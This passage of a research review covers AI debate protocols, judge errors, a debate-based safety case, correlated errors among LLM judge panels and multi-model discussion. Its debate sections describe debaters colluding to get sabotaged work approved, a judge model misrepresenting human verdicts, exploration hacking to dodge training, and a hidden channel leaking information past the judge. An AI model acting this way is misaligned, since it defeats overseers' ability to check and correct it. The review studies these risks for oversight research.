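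It is impossible to do much better. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach at most about $2^\ell$ different positions across all possible readings. If the answer can depend on any of the $n$ bits of the question, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so $\ell$ must be at least about $\log_2 n$. Letting the judge choose positions at random saves at most a few bits.

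Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a one-million-bit input and say it needs around 20 queries, however complex the problem. Twenty is roughly the base-2 logarithm of a million, and it is right only when the circuit is not much larger than the input. Their formula gives 43 queries if the circuit has $n^2$ gates and 63 if it has $n^3$, which are both still tiny compared with a million.

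The debaters have to do more work than the judge, since Alice's record is as long as the computation and Bob has to find the one bad gate in it. The theorem also goes back to the 2018 assumption that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a logarithmic number of queries is still enough when the debaters' computing power is limited, and how that number changes when some of the queries are about human values instead of bits in a transcript.

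## What the proofs assume about judges and debaters

The proofs assume that judges answer small questions correctly and that debaters aim only to win. Real people make mistakes on such questions, and a model may have other aims. Researchers have started to relax these assumptions, and some of the guarantees weaken less than others when they do.

### The judge answers small questions correctly

Debate can still work when the judge makes random mistakes, but it needs more runs. In the example with 99 papers at each of three levels, an honest Alice has to win all 293 runs. If the person judging the final question errs at random 1% of the time, she has about a 5% chance of winning them all. Alice could instead be judged dishonest only if she loses clearly more than 1% of the runs. A lying Alice loses at least 2.5% of them, so roughly 1,600 runs would distinguish her from an honest Alice with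 about 99% confidence.

Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones, because asking the judge again produces the same wrong answer. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the causes. Alice decides how to split her claim, so she can look for a split in which the judge gets all the smallest pieces wrong.

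Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argues that a diverse jury may reduce the risk. An argument that exploits one juror's bias may fail on a juror with different biases. But if most jurors share a bias, a majority vote preserves it, and adding more jurors who share it doesn't help. *Judge hacking* leaves open how to use jurors' confidence, how much diversity helps, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether to mix people with models. It also stresses the worst case. A jury that is right on 95% of ordinary questions offers little protection if debaters can steer towards the other 5%.

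In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) instead builds the judge's errors into the game. Suppose the judge is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but nobody knows which. Bob may then choose up to that fraction of the questions and overwrite the judge's answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds up whichever answers Bob overwrites. As in the protocols for fragile arguments, the guarantee covers only robust arguments.

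It is hard to decide which questions the fraction should refer to. People may be right about nearly all the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters ask them very strange ones. Those questions could all be within the fraction $\varepsilon$ whose answers Bob may overwrite. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai gave an extreme case where the debate is about whether one particular computer program ever halts and $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of all programs. Bob can overwrite every answer relevant to that program, so Alice loses unless she can prove the result without the judge.

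Dai also asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ without knowing the right answers. Irving suggested having larger teams of experts spend longer on some questions, as a partial check. He also suggested raising $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lowering it a little, though he admitted this "isn't amazing". The chosen $\varepsilon$ would then depend on what lets the system do useful work rather than on how often people are wrong.

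### A correct verdict is enough

A debate can reach the right verdict and still influence what the judge believes about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice proves that it is, but she selects evidence hinting that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debate isn't about maintenance, so her opponent, Bob, has no reason to contest the hint.

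Their mathematical version uses doubly-efficient debate with random human answers. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next bit of the record is 1, and a random number that both debaters help to choose then sets the bit. Let $Q$ be a hidden fact with the value +1 or −1. Alice estimates each probability honestly, then reports

$$\hat p_t = \bar p_t + \Delta Q,$$

where $\bar p_t$ is her honest estimate and $\Delta$ is a small shift. Bob objects only if her number differs from his own estimate by at least $1/(2d)$, where $d$ is about $150K$ and $K$ measures how sensitive the computation is to small errors. If $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the computation's own chance of answering "yes". The shift costs her almost nothing.

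With $K = 1$, she can shift each probability by up to 1/2,400, or 0.04 percentage points. The record then resembles many tosses of a slightly loaded coin. One toss reveals almost nothing about $Q$, but over $T$ steps the information grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$ until it levels off. At the largest safe shift, revealing a substantial part of $Q$ takes on the order of 2,400², or 5.8 million, steps, which is a long record, but debate is meant for long computations.

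As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob also challenge Alice's average error over the last $W$ steps. A steady shift shows up in this average because honest estimation errors tend to cancel out. An unbiased Alice still wins with probability at least 3/5, but one who shifts her estimates by $1/(d\sqrt{W})$ or more wins with probability at most 1/150. The new challenge catches previously safe shifts only if the window is longer than 256 steps, and it gives the judge more to check. It also catches only steady shifts. If $Q$ is +1, Alice could raise the odd-numbered estimates and lower the even-numbered ones, and do the reverse if $Q$ is −1, keeping her average error at zero in both cases.

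None of this weakens the original guarantee about the verdict. The theorem measures how much the record reveals about $Q$, whether or not the judge notices. It therefore proves that Alice has a hidden channel, but experiments would have to show whether that channel would sway a person.

### The gap between AI and judge is one of computation

The proofs assume that the AI's advantage over the judge is more computing power. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think the advantage will more often be something the AI has learned. They suspect that when a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, appears to solve a problem that is intractable in general, it has learned regularities in the cases that nature produces.

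Lechner and colleagues model a proposer and a critic debating $T$ questions, one at a time, and count how many of the proposer's answers are wrong. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face, so they have to learn what convinces this judge. They see only the verdicts, never the correct answers.

In one example, the debaters argue the same yes-or-no question repeatedly. The proposer can use a decisive argument, which leads the judge to the right answer whatever the critic replies, or a weak one, which leads the judge to adopt the critic's reply. A quarter of the time, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. It should then lose and try something else, but if the critic concedes, the proposer wins, has no incentive to change, and keeps giving the wrong answer forever.

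A critic that always concedes is optimal if the goal is to minimise losses in the worst case, because every critic loses every round against a perfect proposer. Lechner and colleagues therefore prefer to minimise *regret*, which counts only the losses a debater could have avoided. A critic that minimises regret always contests, and the expected number of wrong answers falls from at least $T/4$ to at most 1.5. In practice, a critic rewarded for each win would probably learn to contest in this example anyway.

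They also prove that opposed debaters can do worse than cooperating ones, where cooperating means choosing arguments that help both debaters learn the truth quickly, not fooling the judge together. In their example, opponents who minimise worst-case regret can be wrong on half the questions, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. This result is weaker than it sounds. Some questions in the example are so hard to argue that even the best proposer loses half the time, so a proposer can meet the worst-case standard while repeatedly guessing at random on an easy question. The standard doesn't require this guessing, though, and an opposed proposer that remembered its first verdict on the easy question would also make only one mistake.

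The result about false verdicts is more worrying. Suppose cooperating debaters with a perfect judge make at most $d$ mistakes while learning (this $d$ is unrelated to the one above). If $k$ verdicts are false, there are cases where every strategy makes on the order of $k \times d$ mistakes. With $d = 20$, a hundred false verdicts could lead to roughly 2,000 wrong answers. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, $k$ false labels add about $k$ mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. Lechner and colleagues give a strategy that makes at most $16kd$ mistakes on average, so learning from an imperfect judge is still possible.

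### Both debaters try to win

The soundness guarantee holds only if Bob tries to win. In the prime-counting example, Alice's total was false but her count for the lower half was true. If Bob picks that half, the debate ends at a true statement and the judge accepts the false total.

The score gives Bob no reason to do this, since he loses whatever Alice gains. But two copies of the same model might share an aim that outweighs the score, such as getting sabotaged work approved. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model standing in for the human judge could join in by deliberately misrepresenting what a person would decide.

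Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try their hardest to win. They would start debate training with models that are not misaligned enough to collude, and train them in a way that "locally precludes collusion". If one debater sometimes exposes the other's errors, it gets more reward for doing so than for overlooking them, so training should reinforce this behavior.

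This plan is reasonable, but it requires evidence about the starting model that debate can't provide. When Bob deliberately ignores an error, the debate can look the same to the judge as one with no error.

### Training reaches the equilibrium

The guarantees apply at an *equilibrium*, where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. Li and colleagues show that if debaters maximise their expected win rates under the paper's protocol, the resulting equilibrium is honest on all but a small fraction of questions. But training adjusts debaters in small steps, so it can get stuck where no small change helps even though a large one would.

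Buhl and colleagues worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, Bob might never raise a strong objection that he doesn't want people to learn about. His reward would level off, just as it would if he had run out of better strategies.

One test they propose is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was already playing as well as she could. The test would fail if Bob were holding back too. Another idea is to sample many attempts from a trusted model and use the best to estimate how much improvement training should have produced. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to reliably rule out exploration hacking, and they expect this to require new methods for examining a model's internals.

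### A safety case built on debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The developer has to show that the agent won't sabotage the research.

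The argument compares the actual debate with a full debate, in which the debaters would follow every possible argument and counterargument and the judge would rule on every path. Nobody could run the full debate in practice. The table lists the main premises of the case, along with the theorems that appeared after the sketch.

| Premise | Support | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters of manageable size can be in equilibrium | Prover-estimator theorem, with no practical way to find Bob | Proof |
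| Training has settled | Rewards stop rising and outputs look reasonable | Experiment |
| It has settled near the best equilibrium | A theorem about much simpler games, and no reliable test for exploration hacking | Neither |
| At that equilibrium, debate nearly matches the full debate | Prover-estimator theorem, for stable arguments | Proof |
| The arguments that matter are stable | Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence blank | Neither |
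| The structure of the full debate leads to the truth | Informal theoretical arguments | Neither |
| People judge the final questions without much systematic error | Trial debates on questions with known answers | Experiment |
| The judge model imitates those people faithfully | Tests of whether it is capable of scheming | Experiment |
| Accuracy doesn't fall during use | Continued debate training, with a proven bound if the training signal is perfect | Partly proof |
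| Sabotage would take many bad actions | Experts' analysis of possible attacks | Neither |
| The agent takes fewer bad actions than that per run | A calculation from the error rate and the number needed | Proof, if both numbers are right |

A developer would still have to run most of the experiments in the table. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

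Prover-estimator debate rejects fragile arguments, so it becomes less useful before it becomes unsafe. This makes the missing evidence for stability less dangerous than it looks. The premise about truth is a bigger concern, because a debater might use one word in two senses in different branches of an argument, and a judge who sees only the end of one branch wouldn't notice. Cross-examination is designed to catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

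The sketch also defines honesty as giving correct answers. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a paper could contain only true claims and still mislead, a gap that Holland and colleagues later formalised. As a further safeguard, a checker model would debate each paper several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time. This helps against random errors, but a paper that exploits a systematic error could still pass every debate.

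The last two premises restrict where the argument applies. An agent that is right 95% of the time and takes 1,000 actions makes about 50 errors, and Buhl and colleagues assume that each one does as much harm as possible. The argument therefore works only if sabotage requires well over 50 bad actions. If a single error could be disastrous, retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues expect the most dangerous superhuman systems to pose this problem, but they hope that earlier systems could do useful safety research under these restrictions.

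*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after developers have built it. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it specifies how to train the agent and how to keep retraining it in use. But of the three hazards it identifies (research sabotage, malicious code and the agent's escape from the datacentre), it addresses only the first in detail.

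## Panels of judges and the problem of shared errors

A panel is a precaution against one judge's mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet published a mathematical argument for it in 1785. His result, now called the *jury theorem*, shows that a majority of mediocre judges can be far more reliable than any one of them.

### The jury theorem and its conditions

Suppose an odd number of judges choose between two verdicts, such as "sound" and "flawed". Each judge is right with the same probability $p$, which is above one half, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another any more likely. A majority vote is then right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least two are right is

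$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

If five judges make independent errors and each is right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right 83.7% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and larger panels do even worse.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose two judges each misjudge 60 of 200 reports. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about 18 reports. If they are wrong on exactly the same 60, their error correlation $r$ is 1. For two judges with the same error rate $e$,

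$$r = \frac{\text{share of reports both misjudge} - e^2}{e(1-e)}.$$

Sharing 39 errors gives $r = (0.195 - 0.09)/0.21 = 0.5$.

Averaging $n$ independent votes divides the variance of the average by $n$. When the votes are correlated, the variance falls by a smaller factor, the *effective number of votes*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

At $r = 0.5$, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent votes, and nine are equivalent to 1.8. Adding more judges can't raise this above two, because the formula approaches $1/r$ as $n$ grows.

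The *beta-binomial model* can be used to estimate how often a majority of judges is right when their errors are correlated. Each report has its own probability that a judge will get it right, and the judges vote independently with that probability. The probability varies across reports according to a beta distribution with parameters $ps$ and $(1-p)s$, where $p$ is a judge's average accuracy, $r$ is the correlation between judges, and $s = 1/r - 1$. With three judges, $p = 0.7$ and $r = 0.5$, all three are right on 53.55% of reports and exactly two are right on 17.85%. The majority is right 71.4% of the time, only 1.4 percentage points more than one judge.

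| Judges, each right 70% of the time | Majority right, r = 0 | Majority right, r = 0.2 | Majority right, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.5% | 71.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 76.5% | 71.9% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 81.8% | 72.8% |

At $r = 0.5$, nearly all the judges are right together on most reports and wrong together on most of the rest, so extra votes seldom change the outcome. Even at $r = 0.2$, a panel needs nine judges to match three independent ones.

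### The original case for panels

When Verga and colleagues proposed panels in 2024, researchers usually used one large model, GPT-4, as the grader. The panel combined three smaller models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The judges compared answers to factual questions with a reference answer. Verga and colleagues measured agreement with human graders by *Cohen's kappa*, which is $(a - c)/(1 - c)$, where $a$ is the share of answers on which two graders agree and $c$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. On one set of questions, the panel scored 0.763 and GPT-4 scored 0.627. The panel also cost about an eighth as much to run as GPT-4.

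Much of that lead came from a weak baseline. When the researchers told GPT-4 not to "overthink", its score rose to 0.725. Haiku alone scored 0.749. Across three sets of questions, the panel beat its best member twice, by 0.014 and 0.004, and lost to it once, by 0.006.

The panel did more to cancel out individual biases. On one test, each judge that was also being graded scored its own answers higher than any other judge did. On another, the differences between the panel's scores and the human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across models, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5. Voting helps with this kind of bias because each judge favours a different model.

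### Models that are wrong together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of the excess may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but a panel will still vote for the tempting answer.

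Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a stricter measure. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The paper's measure, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa, removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. It also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and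 compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the models, the more alike their mistakes were, and question difficulty explained little of this. The most accurate models may therefore add the least to one another on a panel.

A judge can also share errors with the model it is judging. In another of Goel and colleagues' experiments, nine judges marked answers from 39 models without seeing the correct ones. The judge Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

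Kim and Garg's team describe how a judge that reaches the same wrong answer as the author marks it as correct. Leaving the author off the panel doesn't solve the problem. If the author of the coffee report and all its judges misclassify the former drinkers, the panel will approve the report unanimously.

### What a panel adds to its best member

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven families as judges on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The task was to label whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The judges' average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached a correct majority about 94% of the time, but this panel did so 72.0% of the time.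 All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The judges never saw one another's answers, so conformity cannot explain the shared errors.

The best single judge scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This comparison is a little unfair to the panel, since nobody can identify the best judge without knowing some correct answers. Some of the errors were also readings that many people shared. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. A simulated panel of ten people was worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes across the three datasets.

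Changing the prompt did little to make the models more independent. Rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness left the correlation between models almost unchanged, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46. Using models from different developers also helped little. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, enlarged the panel to 32 models on the same three datasets, but by the same formula it was still worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes. The 32 models were worth between 2.3 and 3.75 people when the goal was to reproduce how people split among answers (say, 60/30/10 among three) instead of picking the most popular one. Li, Yu and Li projected that doubling the panel would add at most 0.12 to that figure.

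Asking one model several times is cheaper than using several models. Yang, Hou and Yang tested repeated voting in a July 2026 audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, on 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. Going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, only from 0.463 to 0.482. This result alone is weak evidence against voting, because the model's single-vote accuracy was below chance, and the jury theorem predicts that five independent votes would have lowered it to about 0.43.

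The other repeated-vote panels in the audit are better evidence. Predictions that assumed independence had a median error of 7.8 percentage points on this test and 9.3 on another, compared with 0.8 and 0.4 for the beta-binomial model. Yang and colleagues estimated $r$ from the same votes, which makes a good fit easier, but the correlations were very high. On the misleading pairs, they ranged from 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and from 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At $r = 0.7$, even unlimited votes from one model are equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Panels that mixed model families also fell short of the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

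A judge with a different design may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three ordinary language models with Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning, on work that people had graded. When Jev made its most confident errors, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. People had often disagreed about these cases, so some of the errors may reflect grading conventions that the judges were never told about.

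Rao and Callison-Burch also formed juries by taking the judges' median verdict. No median jury clearly beat the most accurate judge in any condition, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for its advantage never lay entirely above zero. A small gain could have gone undetected in these samples, but the results give no reason to expect a large one.

Agreement among judges can be a poor guide to truth. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked models to predict the results of A/B tests, in which companies show users two versions of something to see which does better. Two judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than either agreed with the actual results.

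### When panels have helped

In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations checked product data for online shops. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed every individual judge. Correlation averaged 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt for a model already on the panel.

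*GPBam* (2026), a test of legal reasoning, cites a larger gain in the marking of German law exams. Pooling three models' marks raised agreement with the examiners by up to 0.15 over the best single model, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. The models had the full grading materials, which may have left them fewer gaps to fill with the same mistaken assumptions.

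Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, used a panel for a task close to oversight: detecting science and mathematics solutions that reached the right answer by guessing or another improper shortcut. Experts labelled 300 solutions for comparison. One model agreed with them 71.6% of the time, and a three-model panel agreed 75.4% of the time. The team had also revised the prompts, so voting may not explain the whole gain.

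Choosing members for their differences can also help. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and allowed at most two replacements. In all eight tests, they found a panel that was both more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth individually but duplicated other strong models, while the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. They chose and scored the panels on the same questions, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

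Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, went further and chose a new panel for every item. Their system, Jury-on-Demand, works in four steps:

1. People score a set of training examples, and ten models judge the same examples.
2. For each model, the system learns to predict when its score will be close to the human one, using features such as the text's length, readability and topic.
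3. For a new item, it selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability.
4. It averages their scores, giving more weight to the judges it expects to be more reliable.

One task was to judge whether an answer was supported by its source documents. Each method's score showed how closely its ranking of the answers matched the human ranking, with 1 for a perfect match. Jury-on-Demand scored 0.68, a fixed set of weights learned from human scores 0.65, the best single judge 0.63, and a plain average of all ten judges 0.58. Most of the improvement over the plain average thus came from learning which judges to trust in general, and choosing judges for each item added the last 0.03.

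The system requires human scores, which are scarcest for work that people cannot check, and what it learned transferred only partly to new subject areas. But its predictions could also be used to decide when to call in a person, because the panel failed more often when the system predicted that even its best judges would be unreliable.

### Rules for combining votes

Majority rule treats approving bad work and rejecting good work as equally serious errors. When approving bad work is worse, an overseer can require unanimous approval. *Vibe Coding on Trial* used this rule for database queries that the researchers could check by running them. The opposite rule approves a report if at least one judge does. The table shows the effect of each rule, using the beta-binomial model for judges who correctly judge 70% of sound reports and 70% of flawed ones.

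| Rule for three judges | Flawed approved, r = 0 | Flawed approved, r = 0.5 | Sound rejected, r = 0 | Sound rejected, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Majority | 22% | 29% | 22% | 29% |
| All must approve | 3% | 15% | 66% | 46% |
| One approval is enough | 66% | 46% | 3% | 15% |

At $r = 0.5$, requiring unanimity still halves the number of flawed reports approved, while majority rule barely changes it. But unanimous panels approve more than five times as many flawed reports as they would if the judges were independent, and they reject almost half of the sound reports.

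Real panels show the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. If an overseer accepted unanimous verdicts and sent only the rest to a person, that person would never see the errors that every judge made.

In Ren and colleagues' panel, by contrast, a judge could not vote on a solution it had written, and both remaining judges then had to agree before the panel reported a shortcut. This prevented self-grading but lowered agreement with the experts from 77.7% to 75.4%. Overall, the panel wrongly flagged 17% of legitimate solutions and missed 39% of those with shortcuts. These error rates are much better suited to a cautious estimate of how common shortcuts are than to a safety check.

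Weighted voting reduces the influence of weak judges, but it can't correct errors the strong ones share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, weighting judges by their accuracy raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that estimates each judge's error rates without the correct answers lowered it to 70.7%. Weighting by the correlations between judges helped on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

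For numerical scores, *GPBam* uses the median, which limits the effect of one unusually strict or lenient judge. If three judges give an essay 4, 12 and 13 points, the median is 12 and the average is 9.7. Averaging works better when the judges err in different directions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that two judges were enough to reduce the average bias and that going beyond three helped little. If all the judges lean the same way, the average keeps their shared bias, as *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) showed with panels of five.

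### How to test a panel for independence

An overseer can learn little from the number of judges or the variety of brand names, so they have to measure how the judges fail. The published methods suggest the following test for judges who vote alone. Judges who first watch the same debate or deliberate together share more influences and would need to be tested under those conditions.

1. **Collect cases with known verdicts.** They should resemble the real work and include planted flaws. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the estimate of effective votes settled after about 200 cases.
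2. **Record each judge's errors separately.** Calculate the correlation for every pair of judges, then the effective number of votes. Sound and flawed cases need separate calculations, because a panel might share few false alarms and still miss all the same flaws.
3. **Allow for difficulty.** Any judges will share some errors on hard cases. To see how many, shuffle each judge's errors among cases of similar difficulty and recalculate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average correlation after shuffling was 0.06, and none of 10,000 shuffles reached the observed 0.39.
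4. **Compare the panel with its best member.** Choose that member on one set of cases and make the comparison on another, so that luck doesn't decide which judge looks best.
5. **Remove one judge at a time.** Removing any of six judges from the nine-model panel made it *more* accurate. Taking out Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its accuracy by 1.3 points.

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used a version of the last step that doesn't require correct answers. It removed GPT-5.4 Thinking from a panel of three, and the other two judges tied on 22% of verdicts. The third vote therefore often decides the result, but correct answers are needed to check whether it decides well. An overseer who has real outcomes for even a few cases can learn more by comparing how strongly the judges agree with one another and with those outcomes, as *The Judge Knows When It Knows* does.

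*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* recommends caution when a panel's effective votes are fewer than half its members. This rule is much stricter for large panels, since a panel of three passes with a correlation between judges of up to 0.5, but a panel of nine passes only up to 0.125. A large panel could fail this test and still be more accurate than a small one that passes. The measured gain over the best single judge is a better basis for deciding whether to pay for extra judges.

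For oversight, the test should also include wrong answers from the model the panel will supervise, to reveal errors that the model and the judges share. If the panel's verdicts are then used as a training reward, judge hacking could change which errors the model makes, so the overseer would have to repeat the test on new outputs during training.

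## Experiments in which models discuss until they agree

The judges in most of those panels never saw one another's answers. Discussion lets models adopt one another's answers, so its value depends on whether they adopt right answers more often than wrong ones.

### The procedure and its first results

Most studies use some version of the procedure that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023:

1. Several models answer the question independently and give their reasoning.
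2. Each model receives the question again, along with its own answer and the others'.
3. Each model writes a revised answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, often two or three.
5. The most common answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

In the usual design, every model reads every message in full and a vote ends the discussion. Motger and colleagues found that the field had settled on this design by convention rather than by systematically comparing it with alternatives.

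Du's team reported gains on six benchmarks, but Huang, Chen and colleagues objected in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024) that a vote over the same number of independent answers does as well as discussion. If so, the benefit comes from having many answers rather than from the discussion.

Some of the early advantage may also have come from how researchers' software read the answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave school mathematics problems to copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. When they extracted the answers with Du's rules, discussion scored 75.3% and a vote without discussion scored 67.0%. When they instead told the models to put the final answer in a fixed format, discussion scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Du's rules had marked many correct answers wrong because they failed to find them in the text. Du's team used different models, so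 these results don't show how much of the original gain was real.

### Why discussion might change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also have a mathematical argument that discussion alone leaves a model's expected belief in the right answer unchanged from round to round. It makes three assumptions:

- Each model gives every possible answer a weight, and its chance of choosing an answer is that answer's share of the total weight.
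- After each round, a model adds 1 to an answer's weight for every participant who gave it, including itself. The reasoning behind the answer makes no difference.
- The participants whose answers a model reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. This holds for identical models that all read one another.

Let $p$ be a model's belief in the right answer, $S$ its total weight and $n$ the number of answers it reads. Its weight on the right answer is $pS$. Each answer it reads is right with probability $p$, so it expects to add $np$ to that weight. Its total weight grows to $S + n$, and its expected new belief is

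$$\frac{pS + np}{S + n} = p.$$

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. A single discussion can still change beliefs a lot. Suppose three copies each start with a weight of 0.6 on the right answer and 0.4 on a wrong one.

| Right answers among the three | Chance | Each copy's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 15% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 40% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 65% |
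| 3 | 21.6% | 90% |

Weighted by their probabilities, the new beliefs average 60%, the same as before. The majority vote becomes slightly less accurate, falling from 64.8% for the three first answers to about 62.6% after one exchange, because the exchange makes the votes more correlated.

The theorem's result depends mainly on the second assumption. If a model could recognise a correct proof when it read one, it would move towards that proof even if only one participant had written it, and discussion would then raise average accuracy. The theorem describes models that respond only to how many participants give each answer, so experiments are needed to show how closely real models resemble them.

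The third assumption fails if, for example, three models are arranged in a line and only the middle one reads both neighbours. It can also fail when the models differ in ability. Choi and colleagues show that the group's combined belief still stays level if all the models read each other and have the same total weight, though a strong model may then lose what a weak one gains.

### Discussion against a plain vote

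Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, and separately five of Llama 3.1-8B, on seven benchmarks. A single copy of Qwen averaged 72.0%, a two-round discussion averaged 73.8%, and a vote on the five copies' first answers averaged 76.9%. After five rounds, the discussion average had fallen to 70.5%. With Llama, the single copy averaged 62.0%, the two-round discussion 69.3% and the vote 72.4%. The vote used five answers per question, compared with fifteen for the two-round discussion.

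For Qwen, the vote led only because of one benchmark, a set of 100 arithmetic problems on which it scored 99% and discussion scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, discussion averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama, the vote still led by about 2.5 points without the arithmetic problems. With GPT-4 and a larger Qwen model, the two methods scored nearly the same.

As the theory predicts, the average accuracy of individual copies stayed mostly flat from the first exchange to the fifth. But these measurements don't capture the effect of the first exchange. On arithmetic, a single Qwen copy working alone was right 81.4% of the time, while the copies in the discussion averaged 54.0% after one exchange. The theory doesn't predict this drop, which suggests that reading the other answers, or just the longer prompt, lowered accuracy.

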